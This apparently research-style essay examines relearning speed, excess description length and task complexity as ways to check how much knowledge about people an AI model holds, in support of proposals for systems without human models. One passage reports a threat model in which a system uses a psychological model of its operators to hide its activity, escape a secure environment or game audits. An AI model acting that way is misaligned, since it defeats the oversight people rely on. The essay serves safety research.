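# Relearning speed as a measure of what an AI model already knows about people

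## What the measure is and why it was proposed

Relearning speed is a measure of what an AI model already contains about a subject. Researchers teach the model the subject and record how many training steps, how many examples or how much text it needs to reach a good score. If it needs very little, it may have had most of the skill beforehand. The measure matters to AI safety proposals for building capable systems without material about human minds and behaviour, in the hope that such systems would be bad at manipulating people. Anyone who builds such a system needs a way to check how much knowledge of people it still contains.

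An ordinary test does not settle what a model already knows about people. Suppose a developer trains a domain-restricted model on mathematics, chemistry and program code, leaving out fiction, conversation, news and psychology as far as possible. The developer then tells it a story in which Anna puts her keys in a drawer and goes out, Ben moves them to a shelf, and Anna comes back for them. Asked where Anna will look first, the model answers "on the shelf", which is wrong because Anna has no way to know that Ben moved them. Perhaps the model has no grasp of false belief at all. Or perhaps it picked up something relevant from comments in the code, or from the way writers of proofs address their readers, but cannot apply it to a question in this form. Structure that is relevant to a task but does not show in a model's answers to ordinary prompts is called latent knowledge.

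Psychologists who study young children have the same difficulty, and Hu and Frank (2024) studied it in language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They use "task demands" for the parts of a test that have nothing to do with the ability under study, such as understanding the question. They gave language models two versions of the same test, one more demanding than the other. For grammar, they asked the model which of two sentences was more correct in the demanding version, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences in the other. Models scored lower on the demanding versions in grammar, word prediction and two kinds of reasoning, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training. Hu and Frank did not test social understanding, but task demands seem likely to greatly lower the score of a model that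 has processed little besides equations and code, because both the form and the content of questions about stories are unfamiliar to it.

The proposed solution is to teach the model the skill and measure how much training it needs. Once a model has trained on a few hundred stories like the one about Anna, unfamiliar wording is no longer a good explanation for failure. But the training may also supply the skill, so the final score is weak evidence of what the model knew at the start. The more useful figure is the number of training tokens, steps, examples or bits the model needs to reach a stated level.

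In pretraining, developers run text through a network and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The loss measures how badly it predicts. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one eighth gives a loss of three bits and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as stories with their answers, which changes the weights again. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. The researcher puts worked examples into the prompt, the text the model receives as input, and the model does better on the next case. With either method, researchers can measure how much the model needs to learn a task by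 counting examples or tokens or, more exactly, by calculating excess description length, the number of bits of generalizable information the model takes up from its training labels.

### Ebbinghaus and the savings formula

The idea goes back to 1885, when the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus pointed out in *Memory* that testing whether a person can recite a poem gives a yes-or-no result, which hides differences in how much they remember. Someone who learned a poem by heart but can recall only scraps of it half a year later will relearn it noticeably faster than they first learned it, and faster than they would learn a new poem of similar kind and length. Ebbinghaus took this difference as a measure of how much of the poem the person had retained.

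He was his own and only subject. To keep meaning and interest from disturbing the results he memorised series of nonsense syllables. In a typical test he learned eight series of thirteen syllables each, going on until he could recite a series twice without error, and timed the work. After a set interval he relearned the same series to the same standard. He completed 163 of these double tests in 1879 and 1880, at seven intervals from about twenty minutes to 31 days. His result, now known as savings, is the share of effort that the earlier learning spared him:

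savings = (first effort − later effort) ÷ first effort

In his first test at the shortest interval, learning took 1,156 seconds and relearning took 467, a difference of 689. He wanted to count only time spent learning, so he subtracted 85 seconds, his estimate of how long the closing recitations took, from the first figure. That gives 689 ÷ (1,156 − 85), or 64.3%. Without the subtraction the answer would be 59.6%, so even in this simple case the result depends on what the experimenter counts as effort.

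Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment. Dros was the subject and spent some 70 hours on it. They compared his results with those of Ebbinghaus and of Mack and Seitz, the two subjects of an earlier German replication. The average savings, in per cent, were as follows.

| Interval | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
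| 20 minutes | 58.2 | 54.4 | 44.2 | 47.2 |
| 1 hour | 44.2 | 43.2 | 32.5 | 37.3 |
| 9 hours | 35.8 | 28.5 | 27.0 | 27.6 |
| 1 day | 33.7 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 31.7 |
| 2 days | 27.8 | 36.5 | 28.6 | 23.0 |
| 6 days | 25.4 | 30.9 | 20.5 | 16.8 |
| 31 days | 21.1 | 25.8 | 20.1 | 4.1 |

The curves have much the same shape, falling steeply in the first hours and slowly afterwards. But individual results vary widely around the averages. In the 45 tests Ebbinghaus ran at 31 days, they ranged from 6.5% to 43.7%, so a single relearning run is weak evidence.

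The low figure for Dros at 31 days is based on repetitions; in seconds, the same relearning gives savings of 9.0%. Dros had also learned all the lists for that interval near the start of the project, and over 75 days he needed more and more time to learn new lists, perhaps because of fatigue or interference between lists. This affects the result because the formula is accurate only if the learner stays the same apart from the memory in question. When Murre and Dros corrected for this drift, the figure rose to 13.7%.

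Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, reanalysed the Ebbinghaus experiment most relevant to checking AI models. Ebbinghaus read lists a fixed number of times, often too few to master them, and learned them fully the next day. A set of lists he had not read before took 1,270 seconds to learn, compared with 1,167 seconds after eight readings the day before and 1,078 after sixteen. Eight readings are only about a quarter of what he needed to recite such a list, so he would have failed a recitation test on the first day, but they still reduced his learning time on the second. People who test a model for traces of excluded material hope to find a similar effect.

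Murre and Chessa also prove when savings can count as a direct reading of memory. Let memory strength grow in proportion to learning time, at a rate *v*, and let a fraction *f* of it survive the interval. If the first learning took time *L* and the second *L*ₜ, relearning has to make up exactly what has gone:

*vL* = *f* · *vL* + *vL*ₜ, and therefore (*L* − *L*ₜ) ÷ *L* = *f*

Savings then equal the surviving fraction, regardless of the learner's speed or the standard of mastery the experimenter sets. The proof assumes that learning proceeds at a constant rate. Ebbinghaus's data fit this assumption well, but neural networks generally don't, because their loss tends to fall quickly early in training and slowly later. A 50% saving in a model therefore doesn't show that half of the knowledge was already there.

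The method also cannot measure forgetting of very easy material, as Murre and Dros note. A person who masters a list in one trial will need one trial the next time too, whether they remember the list or have completely forgotten it. A task that any competent model learns from two examples is useless for the same reason.

The closest parallel to forgetting in AI research is unlearning, in which developers change a trained model so that it no longer shows some knowledge or skill. A relearning test then fine-tunes the model to see how fast the removed knowledge returns. The formula is harder to apply to a domain-restricted model, because such a model never had a first course of lessons in the subject that anyone could time. The "first effort" must therefore come from somewhere else, ideally from a never-exposed control, which is an otherwise similar model whose training data never contained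 the subject. Ebbinghaus's new poem of similar length served the same purpose.

### Why anyone would want a model ignorant of people

Developers of most leading AI systems train them on vast amounts of human writing and then refine them with human judgements of their answers. The *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, carried a proposal from Ramana Kumar, a researcher at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI. They asked for more practical work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across most fields) that does without "human models", alongside the work that relies on them. They use the term for anything in a system that represents human preferences, approval, thinking or behaviour.

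Part of Kumar and Garrabrant's case is about manipulation. A good psychological model of its operators would make it much easier for a system to hide its activity or break out of a secure environment. The system could infer what mistakes they might make, which loopholes they might overlook and how they might respond to different moves. Kumar and Garrabrant also point out that it is a small step from a system that models people accurately to one that uses the model against them.

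Kumar and Garrabrant give more space to auditing. Suppose a system designs a transit network for a new city, and its operators first run it on invented city data and inspect the plans. If the system has no model of people, a plan that looks good is fair evidence of a good plan, because the system could not have tailored it to the inspectors' judgement. If it does model people, part of its effort may have gone into winning approval, and the inspectors are poorly placed to notice when their approval doesn't match a plan's quality. In information-theoretic terms, the outputs share more information with the judgement meant to check them, so the check is less independent. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the material, whose score becomes a worse measure of understanding as it improves.

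They do not claim that leaving out human models makes an audit fully independent, because developers who reject and repair bad-looking designs over many rounds will select for designs that fool them. But they expect this selection pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that optimises directly for approval.

Simple mistakes in building the system are another concern. A programming error could reverse the sign of the objective, so that the system pursues the opposite of what its developers wanted. This would be far worse if the objective concerned human preferences than if it concerned puzzles. Kumar and Garrabrant think that the worst outcomes depend on information about people, and that a system without this information is less likely to reach them.

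They acknowledge two difficulties. It is unclear how to put a system without human models to good use, since most useful tasks are useful to people and hard to specify without reference to them. The second difficulty, which matters more here, is that information about people leaks in through other topics. A transit network exists for human passengers, and even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever designed it. If that is right, a developer cannot infer that a model knows nothing about people from a list of excluded topics, and someone has to test the finished model.

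Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, agreed that it makes sense to steer AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing, but he thought the larger plan was a poor bet. His main objection was that it would limit performance. People want very few of the things a capable system could do, and it takes a great deal of information to pick those few out. A system that has this information and interprets it correctly already understands people well. A system without it can only improve so far, and developers who accept that limit will lose out to competitors who do not, unless they have a long lead or governments coordinate.

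Keeping information about people out of an AI system can also make the system harder to oversee. People can judge only its results, or they can also judge how it reached them. Feedback on the process is valuable, but it inevitably carries information about the people who give it. A developer who wants to keep that information out has to reward only results and let the system find its own way of reasoning, which may be alien and hard to inspect. Garrabrant accepted this as a real risk, different in kind from the risk of manipulation and not obviously smaller.

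Garrabrant later based his case for a ban on human models on a different ground, that such a ban could be enforced. He thought that overseers with good enough tools might be able to distinguish a system reasoning about physics from one reasoning about people. He saw little hope that they could tell whether a system was reasoning about people to help them or to manipulate them. Shah was more optimistic about oversight in general and was not persuaded. Shah's doubts about competitiveness seem well founded, given how heavily the strongest current systems rely on human text. But Garrabrant's argument has force for narrower systems, provided that developers can verify that a model contains as little knowledge of people as they intended.

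### What counts as knowledge about people

Before anyone can verify this, they have to decide what the model is supposed to lack. The phrase "knowledge about people" covers at least three targets:

- facts about people: that they sleep at night, live in cities, pay taxes and fear snakes;
- skill at inferring mental states, or theory of mind: the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend, including beliefs that are false;
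- prediction of behaviour: what people will do, buy, click on or approve of in given circumstances.

A model can have one of these without the others. It could know many facts about human anatomy and history and still be unable to predict that Anna will look in the drawer. A program trained on ticket sales may forecast next Tuesday's passenger numbers very accurately without representing anyone's beliefs. A model could also, in principle, learn to track what different agents know without learning any facts about human beings. It could learn this from card games or computer networks, where one party has information that another lacks.

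The safety arguments depend on different items in the list. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry that a system will infer our mistakes is mostly about mental states. Their worry that it will anticipate how we might respond to its behaviour requires only prediction. The same is true of auditing, because their own example of a human model is a system that predicts yes-or-no approval of described outcomes, which need not involve any notion of a mind. Facts look like the least dangerous of the three in isolation, though they make the other two easier to apply. So a test built on stories like Anna's cannot show that a model is unable to predict approval. Researchers who report a learning speed should state what they taught the model.

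### Two questions to keep apart

A developer who has chosen a target may still be asking either what the model contains now or how easily it could gain the skill.

A model may contain nothing about false beliefs and yet learn to handle them from fifty examples, because it is good at learning in general, or because it already tracks the values of variables in computer programs and needs only a small adjustment. It would be wrong to conclude from such fast learning that the model understood people all along. Researchers call fine-tuning elicitation when it brings out what a model already has, and teaching in the strict sense when it gives the model something new. The number of examples alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

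Each question matters for a different part of the safety case. An audit's independence depends mainly on what knowledge of people the model contains while it produces the designs being inspected. Manipulation is a longer-term concern. Shah remarked that a sufficiently capable science system with its own goals would have reason to learn about the humans around it, and might do so very quickly. Someone with access to the weights could also deliberately fine-tune the model to teach it about people. In both situations, a model that lacks this knowledge today but can acquire it quickly offers little protection, so how quickly it can learn matters regardless of what it contained at the start.

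## Learning speed measured in bits

Counting examples treats them all alike, but training on a right answer that the model already gives a 90% probability changes little, while training on one it gives 1% may change its predictions a great deal. A finer measure adds up the model's loss, in bits, on each answer before the model trains on it. In information theory, this sum is the length of a message that encodes the answers.

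### Loss as the length of a message

Suppose two people share a model, and one wants to tell the other the answer to a question. They can agree on a code that gives likely answers short codewords and unlikely answers long ones. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that the best code built on the model's predictions uses about −log₂ *p* bits for an answer to which the model gives probability *p*. This is also the model's loss on that answer. An answer with a probability of one half takes one bit, and an answer with a probability of 93% takes about a tenth of a bit.

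Prequential coding (from "predictive sequential") applies this to a model that is still learning. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain it with two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice has a set of questions with the correct answers, which researchers call labels. Bob has only the questions. They hold identical copies of a starting model and have agreed exactly how to train it. They then proceed as follows:

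1. The model predicts the first label.
2. Alice sends Bob the correct label in a code based on that prediction.
3. Both train their copies on the label, so that the copies stay identical.
4. They move on to the next label, with a model that now predicts slightly better.

At the end, Bob has every label and an exact copy of the trained model, though Alice never sent him any of its weights. The total length of her messages, called the prequential code length, is the sum of the model's losses on each label, measured before it trains on that label. This equals the area under the loss curve for the first pass through the data.

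### Excess description length

The code length mixes what the model learned with what it could never have predicted. If half the labels depended on a coin toss, Alice would have to pay for them however well the model learned. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract the cost that remains after training. They measure the final model's average loss on fresh questions of the same kind, multiply it by the number of training labels, and take the result away from the code length:

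EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the first label before the model trains on it, *n* is the number of labels, and *L* is the final test loss. The result is the excess description length.

Take two models that learn to answer yes-or-no questions from eight labelled examples. Their losses, in bits, run as follows.

| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
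| Model A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

Both models end with a test loss of 0.1, so encoding eight new labels would take 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 bits even after training. Subtracting this leaves an EDL of 1.6 bits for model A and 4.2 bits for model B. Both models would have scored at chance on a test before training and about 93% on a test afterwards, so they differ only in their progress between the two tests. If model B were a never-exposed control for model A, the savings would be (4.2 − 1.6) ÷ 4.2, or 62%.

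Eight labels are far too few for a reliable measurement, because one odd question can change the sum. According to Donoway and colleagues, the standard deviation of EDL grows with the square root of the number of examples, so the relative error shrinks as the dataset grows. They recommend reporting a confidence interval and comparing models using the same order of examples or an average over several orders.

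Other researchers split the code length in a similar way. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats the area above the final loss as the length of a description of the final model, so a simple model is one that a learner can reach from few samples. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls this excess "regret" and treats it as a penalty for the complexity of what the model has learned. Both papers measure the excess relative to the final model's loss on the training labels. Donoway and colleagues instead use its loss on fresh questions, which makes a large difference when a model memorises. Suppose the eight labels were coin tosses, and the model trained on them repeatedly until it had memorised all eight. Its loss on those labels would fall to zero, and the regret would be eight bits. Its loss on new coin tosses would still be at least one bit each, so the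 EDL would be about zero.

An older measure, surplus description length (SDL), which Whitney and colleagues proposed in 2021, subtracts the lowest loss that any setting of the model's weights could achieve. If that loss were 0.05 bits per label in the example, SDL would be 2.0 bits for model A and 4.6 for model B. SDL is attractive in theory but hard to calculate, because researchers seldom know the lowest possible loss and estimating it takes an almost unlimited supply of examples. They can calculate EDL from a training log and a test set. With enough data and a training method that approaches the best possible model, the per-example difference between EDL and SDL shrinks to zero.

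Because EDL is measured against the achieved loss, a model that learned nothing can look as if it had the skill all along, which is a problem for anyone checking a domain-restricted model. A third model that learned nothing, with a loss of 1.0 on all eight labels and on the test, would have an EDL of zero, but so could a model that had already mastered the task. EDL can therefore show how much models had to learn only when they end at about the same test loss, and researchers should always report the starting score and final loss with it. Training that worsens the model's general predictions, for instance by overfitting a small dataset, can even make EDL negative.

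### The shape of the curve in elicitation and teaching

Nobody has established that an EDL of 1.6 bits indicates elicitation and 4.2 bits indicates teaching, and any cutoff must depend on the task. Donoway and colleagues propose also looking at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows.

They illustrate teaching with a version of the coupon collector's problem, in which someone buys packets with a random card in each until the set is complete. A task consists of *K* separate pieces of knowledge. Each training example shows one piece at random, and the model answers well only on pieces it has seen. Knowing a piece lowers the loss on it by Δ bits. After *n* examples, the chance that the model has not yet met a given piece is about e^(−n/K). From this Donoway and colleagues derive the expected EDL:

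EDL ≈ *K*Δ × [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) × e^(−n/K)]

With 100 pieces and a gain of one bit for each, the formula gives these values:

| Examples | EDL in bits | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 26.4 | 0.26 |
| 179 | 53.4 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 96.0 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 99.95 | 0.10 |

From ten examples, the model learns at most ten of the hundred pieces. The test covers all hundred, so test loss barely changes and little of what the model learned counts as generalizable. Each further example then adds more than the last, until the model has seen most of the pieces. EDL per example peaks at about 1.8 examples per piece, after which new examples mostly repeat what the model has already seen. Total EDL levels off at 100 bits, the full amount there is to learn.

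In elicitation, the model already has the abilities the task requires, and training only has to identify which ones to use. The first examples provide most of this information, so EDL per example falls from the start. This difference in shape is more useful than a single total, but measuring it takes several training runs on datasets of different sizes.

A researcher could easily miss the rise if the task has few pieces. With *K* = 2, the peak comes after about four examples. If the smallest training set contained fifty, the researcher would see EDL per example only fall, and a skill the model learned from scratch would look like elicitation. This risk is serious for tests of false belief, because their stories often follow one template. Researchers would need to start with very small training sets and repeat those runs many times, since EDL is noisiest there.

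### What raises or lowers the count

Training on random labels is a simple way to check an EDL measurement. If every label is an independent random choice, a model can learn nothing from the training set that helps on the test set, so EDL should be about zero however long the training lasts. A clearly positive value would suggest a fault, such as training questions that reappear in the test set. Shuffling the real labels works for this check only if the possible answers are equally common. If "drawer" is correct in 70% of the stories, it will still be correct in 70% after shuffling, and a model that began at chance will learn to favour it.

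One or two examples can also be enough to settle which of several rules applies. For example, a model might be asked where Anna will look for keys that Ben moved from the drawer to the shelf while she was away. It might already have four rules for choosing an answer: where the keys are now, the first place mentioned in the story, the last place mentioned, or the place where Anna last saw them. The label "drawer" eliminates the first and third. A second story, in which Anna watches Ben move the keys, separates the remaining two because the correct answer is now "shelf". A model that already has all four rules therefore needs only two well-chosen examples to identify the right one. Donoway and colleagues give this explanation for why elicitation can succeed with so little data.

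Entropy is the average surprise of an outcome, and mutual information is the average amount that one quantity reveals about another. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either quantity, so a yes-or-no label provides at most one bit on average. The claim that a label with little entropy can have large mutual information with the rule behind it is therefore overstated. A single label can still provide more than one bit. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", a "yes" provides ten bits and leaves only one possible rule. But this happens only once in 1,024 cases, so the average is about a hundredth of a bit. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) draws the same distinction for examples in a prompt, where one context can save more bits than the entropy of the question in a particular case but not in expectation. A large effect from one hand-picked example is therefore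 not evidence of a typical result.

Learning the answer format looks like early progress. Suppose the training answers all read "Anna will look in the drawer" and the model at first replies with an equation. Its loss drops sharply once it learns to write a sentence of that form, though it may still name the wrong place. In a teaching run, this produces an early burst of easy, generalizable learning, followed by a stretch in which EDL per example falls. A researcher could mistake this pattern for elicitation. Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the words that carry the answer, here "drawer", or teaching the format separately beforehand, both of which reduce task demands.

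EDL also depends on the training algorithm. Donoway and colleagues compare two training runs that differ only in the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. At a tenth of the rate, the loss falls more slowly, so more of the labels are encoded while it is still high and the code is longer, even if both runs end at the same place. They regard this as a true difference in how efficiently the two methods extract information. EDL therefore describes a model together with a training method, and two laboratories that test the same model with different settings should expect different values.

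*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) shows that the training method can greatly affect a related measure, the size of the update a model needs. It introduces TinyLoRA, a way of fine-tuning a model by adjusting very few parameters. The updates often fit in less than one kilobyte and perform nearly as well as full fine-tuning. This works only with large models and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and the training rewards the successful ones. Without reinforcement learning, such small updates are much less effective. The theory of EDL does not yet cover reinforcement learning, because Donoway and colleagues developed it for training on labelled examples.

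EDL is an average over the whole test distribution, so rare cases contribute little to it. If false beliefs matter in one story out of twenty, and learning to handle them saves one bit in each such story, the average improvement is only 0.05 bits per story. A model with no grasp of false belief could have a low EDL because the other nineteen stories are easy for it. Researchers can avoid this by calculating EDL separately for each kind of story.

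EDL also counts only the labels. Bob has the questions from the beginning, so anything the model learns from their text during training adds nothing to EDL. This matters little for arithmetic problems, but a 300-word story about people may contain far more information about them than its one-word answer does. A domain-restricted model could train on several thousand words about jealousy, promises and lost keys while its EDL rose by a few bits. Researchers who want to know how much material about people the model needed should also report the total number of training tokens.

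### Experiments with EDL

*Bits That Count*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports fine-tuning experiments with models of several families and sizes on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching did to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to achieve a large part of its best possible score.

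Donoway and colleagues summarise companion experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with Llama 3 (one to eight billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 14 billion) and TinyStories-1B. In all of these models, as the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation and rose at first in teaching. When the experimenters shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to near zero, as the theory predicts.

In the most informative of these experiments, researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then measured EDL on a task that drew on that skill. The earlier training turned a teaching task into an elicitation task, changed the shape of the curve, and reduced the information thresholds by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers supplied the earlier knowledge themselves, this is good evidence that a model with relevant knowledge needs less information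 to learn a task. It is weaker evidence that a model that needs little information already has relevant knowledge, since there could be other reasons it needs so little.

The experiments also suggest another way to tell elicitation from teaching. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. It matches full fine-tuning until the task requires more information than the added parameters can hold. Donoway and colleagues put this threshold at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter in elicitation and above 1 bit in teaching. With one million trained parameters, the threshold would be between 10,000 and 100,000 bits for elicitation and over a million for teaching. Nobody has yet derived these thresholds from theory, so it is unclear whether they would hold for a model with a very unusual training history.

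### Counting trained parameters

A simpler approach limits how many of the model's parameters training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained only a randomly chosen set of parameters and measured how much of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one this recovered. If the pretrained model scores 40% and full fine-tuning raises that to 80%, a model that reaches 60% has recovered half of the gap.

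As few as 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share recovered followed a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The pattern held across task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families, and for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) trained models on controlled sets of facts, such as the capital of each country, and found that a language model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters would hold 200 bits, the equivalent of 25 characters of plain text, and 10,000 would hold 2.5 kilobytes. The conversion is rough because Allen-Zhu and Li measured the capacity of whole models, and a few scattered parameters inside a finished model may behave differently.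 Even so, 25 characters could not hold the rules of arithmetic, let alone an understanding of English word problems, so nearly everything the model needed to recover half of the gap must have been in the weights that the researchers left unchanged.

It is less certain whether those weights held the particular skill or more general abilities that a small adjustment could combine into it. The number of parameters also does not show how much training data is needed. A researcher may need thousands of examples to find the right values for 100 parameters, so a developer cannot conclude from such a result that a model would learn the task from a handful of stories. The published summary presents the relation between parameters and performance only as a potential way to distinguish elicitation from teaching.

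### Counting the length of a program

It is hard to tell whether a model that needs 50 examples to learn a skill is closer to having it than one that needs 500 trained parameters. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes examples, parameters and prompts comparable by expressing all three in bits. The superficial alignment hypothesis is that a language model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training only brings it to the surface.

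They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a stated score on it. Conditional complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it may also use the weights of a given model. The information that the model contains about the task is then the difference:

information in the model = complexity without the model − complexity with the model

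No general method can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs and treated their lengths as upper bounds. They built three kinds. The first contains compressed training examples, which it unpacks and uses to fine-tune the model. The compression uses the model's own predictions and the kind of code that Alice sends to Bob. The second contains the weights of a trained adapter, usually at 16 bits per parameter. The third contains a compressed prompt with worked examples and leaves the model unchanged. Standard software libraries do not count towards the length.

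The main experiments used three open models: SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. The tasks were solving school math word problems (GSM8K), translating English to French, and following instructions in ways a computer can check (IFEval). Before adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the math problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the larger Olmo3's score to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised the smaller Olmo3's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

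Much of such a program is ordinary code. The script takes up 2,832 bits when the program contains training examples and 3,704 when it contains a prompt. That leaves at most about 1,500 of the 4,358 bits, or fewer than 200 bytes, for mathematics examples. This seems too little to teach a model school mathematics from nothing, so the examples must mainly have shown it what kind of answer the task required.

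Higher scores require far longer programs. The larger Olmo3 reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and the longest programs tested did not substantially improve on that. The smaller Olmo3 needed 5 million bits, about 625 kilobytes, for its best score in mathematics and 25 million bits, about 3 megabytes, for its best score on IFEval. SmolLM3 improved in mathematics until the program was about 6.2 gigabytes long. Because the same model can need half a kilobyte for a fair score and several gigabytes for its best, a claim that a model is "close" to a skill means little unless it states the score.

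Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurement after post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant. SmolLM3's best scores rose from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. The program length needed for high performance changed much more. Lengthening programs beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made hardly any difference, and the researchers conclude that high performance requires less than a kilobyte.

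Part of the explanation may be that the developers had included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval in the post-training of both model families. If so, post-training had taught the tested tasks directly, and the short programs afterwards measured the effect of that recent training. The researchers noted this problem and ran further tests on translation and on e-SNLI, a set of problems about whether one sentence follows from another. A developer who tests a domain-restricted model could have the same problem if the model has been post-trained, since instructions and sample conversations contain a good deal about people.

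They also tried randomly initialised models, which have the same architecture but no training. No program got an untrained Olmo3 of seven billion parameters above 1.1% in mathematics or 26.6% on IFEval, whereas the pretrained version reached 67.6% and 68.5%. The architecture and fine-tuning data alone therefore did not produce the high scores. But this control cannot separate the effect of knowing particular subjects from that of a general ability to read, compare and reason, both of which come from pretraining.

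Program length does not include the effort of finding the program. An adapter of a few hundred kilobytes may take hundreds of thousands of examples to train, but only the adapter counts towards the length. Task complexity is therefore a good measure of how much a person would have to add to a model, but a poor measure of the data or computing time needed to find it.

### What a low bit count shows about the starting model

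Low counts in these experiments can be explained without referring to knowledge of a subject. Suppose a learner starts with a list of possible rules and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to one. It predicts by taking a weighted average over the rules, and after each label it moves weight towards the rules that predicted that label well. If the right rule starts with weight *w*, the learner gives any sequence of correct labels at least *w* times the probability that the right rule gives it. Its total loss therefore exceeds the right rule's by at most −log₂ *w* bits. This excess is at most two bits if the right rule starts with a weight of one quarter, and at most sixteen bits if it starts with a weight of 1 in 65,536.

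Neural networks do not keep such a list, but the comparison makes the inference clearer. A low count shows that the starting model and its training algorithm together favour the right rule, or another rule that gives nearly the same answers, but it does not show why they do.

The model may have already learned about the subject, or the right rule may resemble something it learned from program code. It may also have a general bias toward simple rules, which would make any short rule easy to learn, even one unrelated to people. Models of all three kinds could have an EDL of 1.6 bits but differ in how they handle other questions about people, and EDL on this one task would not reveal the difference.

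The model may also have learned a substitute for the right rule. If every story in both the training set and the test set has Ben move the keys while Anna is away, "the place that the story mentions first" is always the correct answer. A model that uses this rule can reach a low test loss and a low EDL without tracking Anna's beliefs. Donoway and colleagues state that EDL measures improvement in prediction however it came about, and that models with similar EDLs may work very differently inside. They add that a model may absorb enough information to predict labels correctly without any meaningful representation of the concepts behind them.

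Fast learning can also come from the teaching material. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked them for small blue circles, which they had never seen. They measured learning speed as the inverse of the number of training steps a generator needed to reach 80% accuracy on the new combination. Increasing the contrast between red and blue made the generators learn colour faster, and increasing the difference in size made them learn size faster. Similarly, stories that spell out who saw what will probably teach the concept of false belief faster than stories that leave the reader to infer it, so two models can be compared only if they learn from the same stories.

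Park and colleagues also support the idea behind the measure, with a direct demonstration of latent knowledge that does not rely on learning speed. At a certain point in training, they could make a generator produce small blue circles by altering its internal representations, although it could not yet produce them in response to the normal input, so the ability was present before an ordinary test could find it. These were toy models with two or three concepts, and Park and colleagues hypothesize that the result extends to large models.

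*Bits That Count* claims that patterns in EDL reliably distinguish elicitation from teaching, and that controlled experiments link these patterns causally to prior knowledge of the task. This is a stronger claim than the argument so far supports, but it is plausible for the models the paper covers. The experimenters could add a skill and watch the curve change, and the pattern recurred in models of different sizes, which suggests that greater general ability does not by itself turn a teaching curve into an elicitation curve. A domain-restricted model is a harder case when its general ability is high and it knows almost nothing about people. To find out what EDL looks like there, researchers would have to vary ability and knowledge independently, and teaching a model multiplication before a related task varies only its knowledge.

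Task complexity has the same gap. The information a model holds about a task is the difference between the length of the shortest program that solves the task without the model and the length of the shortest one that solves it with the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could estimate only the second length, because they had no good way to find the shortest program that solves school mathematics without a model. For a narrow test about people, the length without a model may itself be small. If every story follows one template, a programmer could solve them with a few lines of code that look up where the object was when the character left. If a model then needs only half a kilobyte to solve them, that is mostly because the test is simple. A program that short for varied stories, with many characters, motives and ways of being mistaken, would be much stronger evidence about the model.

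The bit count is more directly useful for judging how easily someone could give a model the skill, whatever makes it easy. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using task complexity this way to judge whether releasing a model's weights makes a dangerous task easier. But their figures are upper bounds, so a high count may only mean that nobody has found the short program yet. For example, the tiny updates that work with reinforcement learning fail without it. A developer who relies on slow learning as a safeguard should therefore try several training methods and report the lowest bit count, because someone who wants to add the skill can choose the method that needs the fewest bits.

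## Relearning tests in research on unlearning

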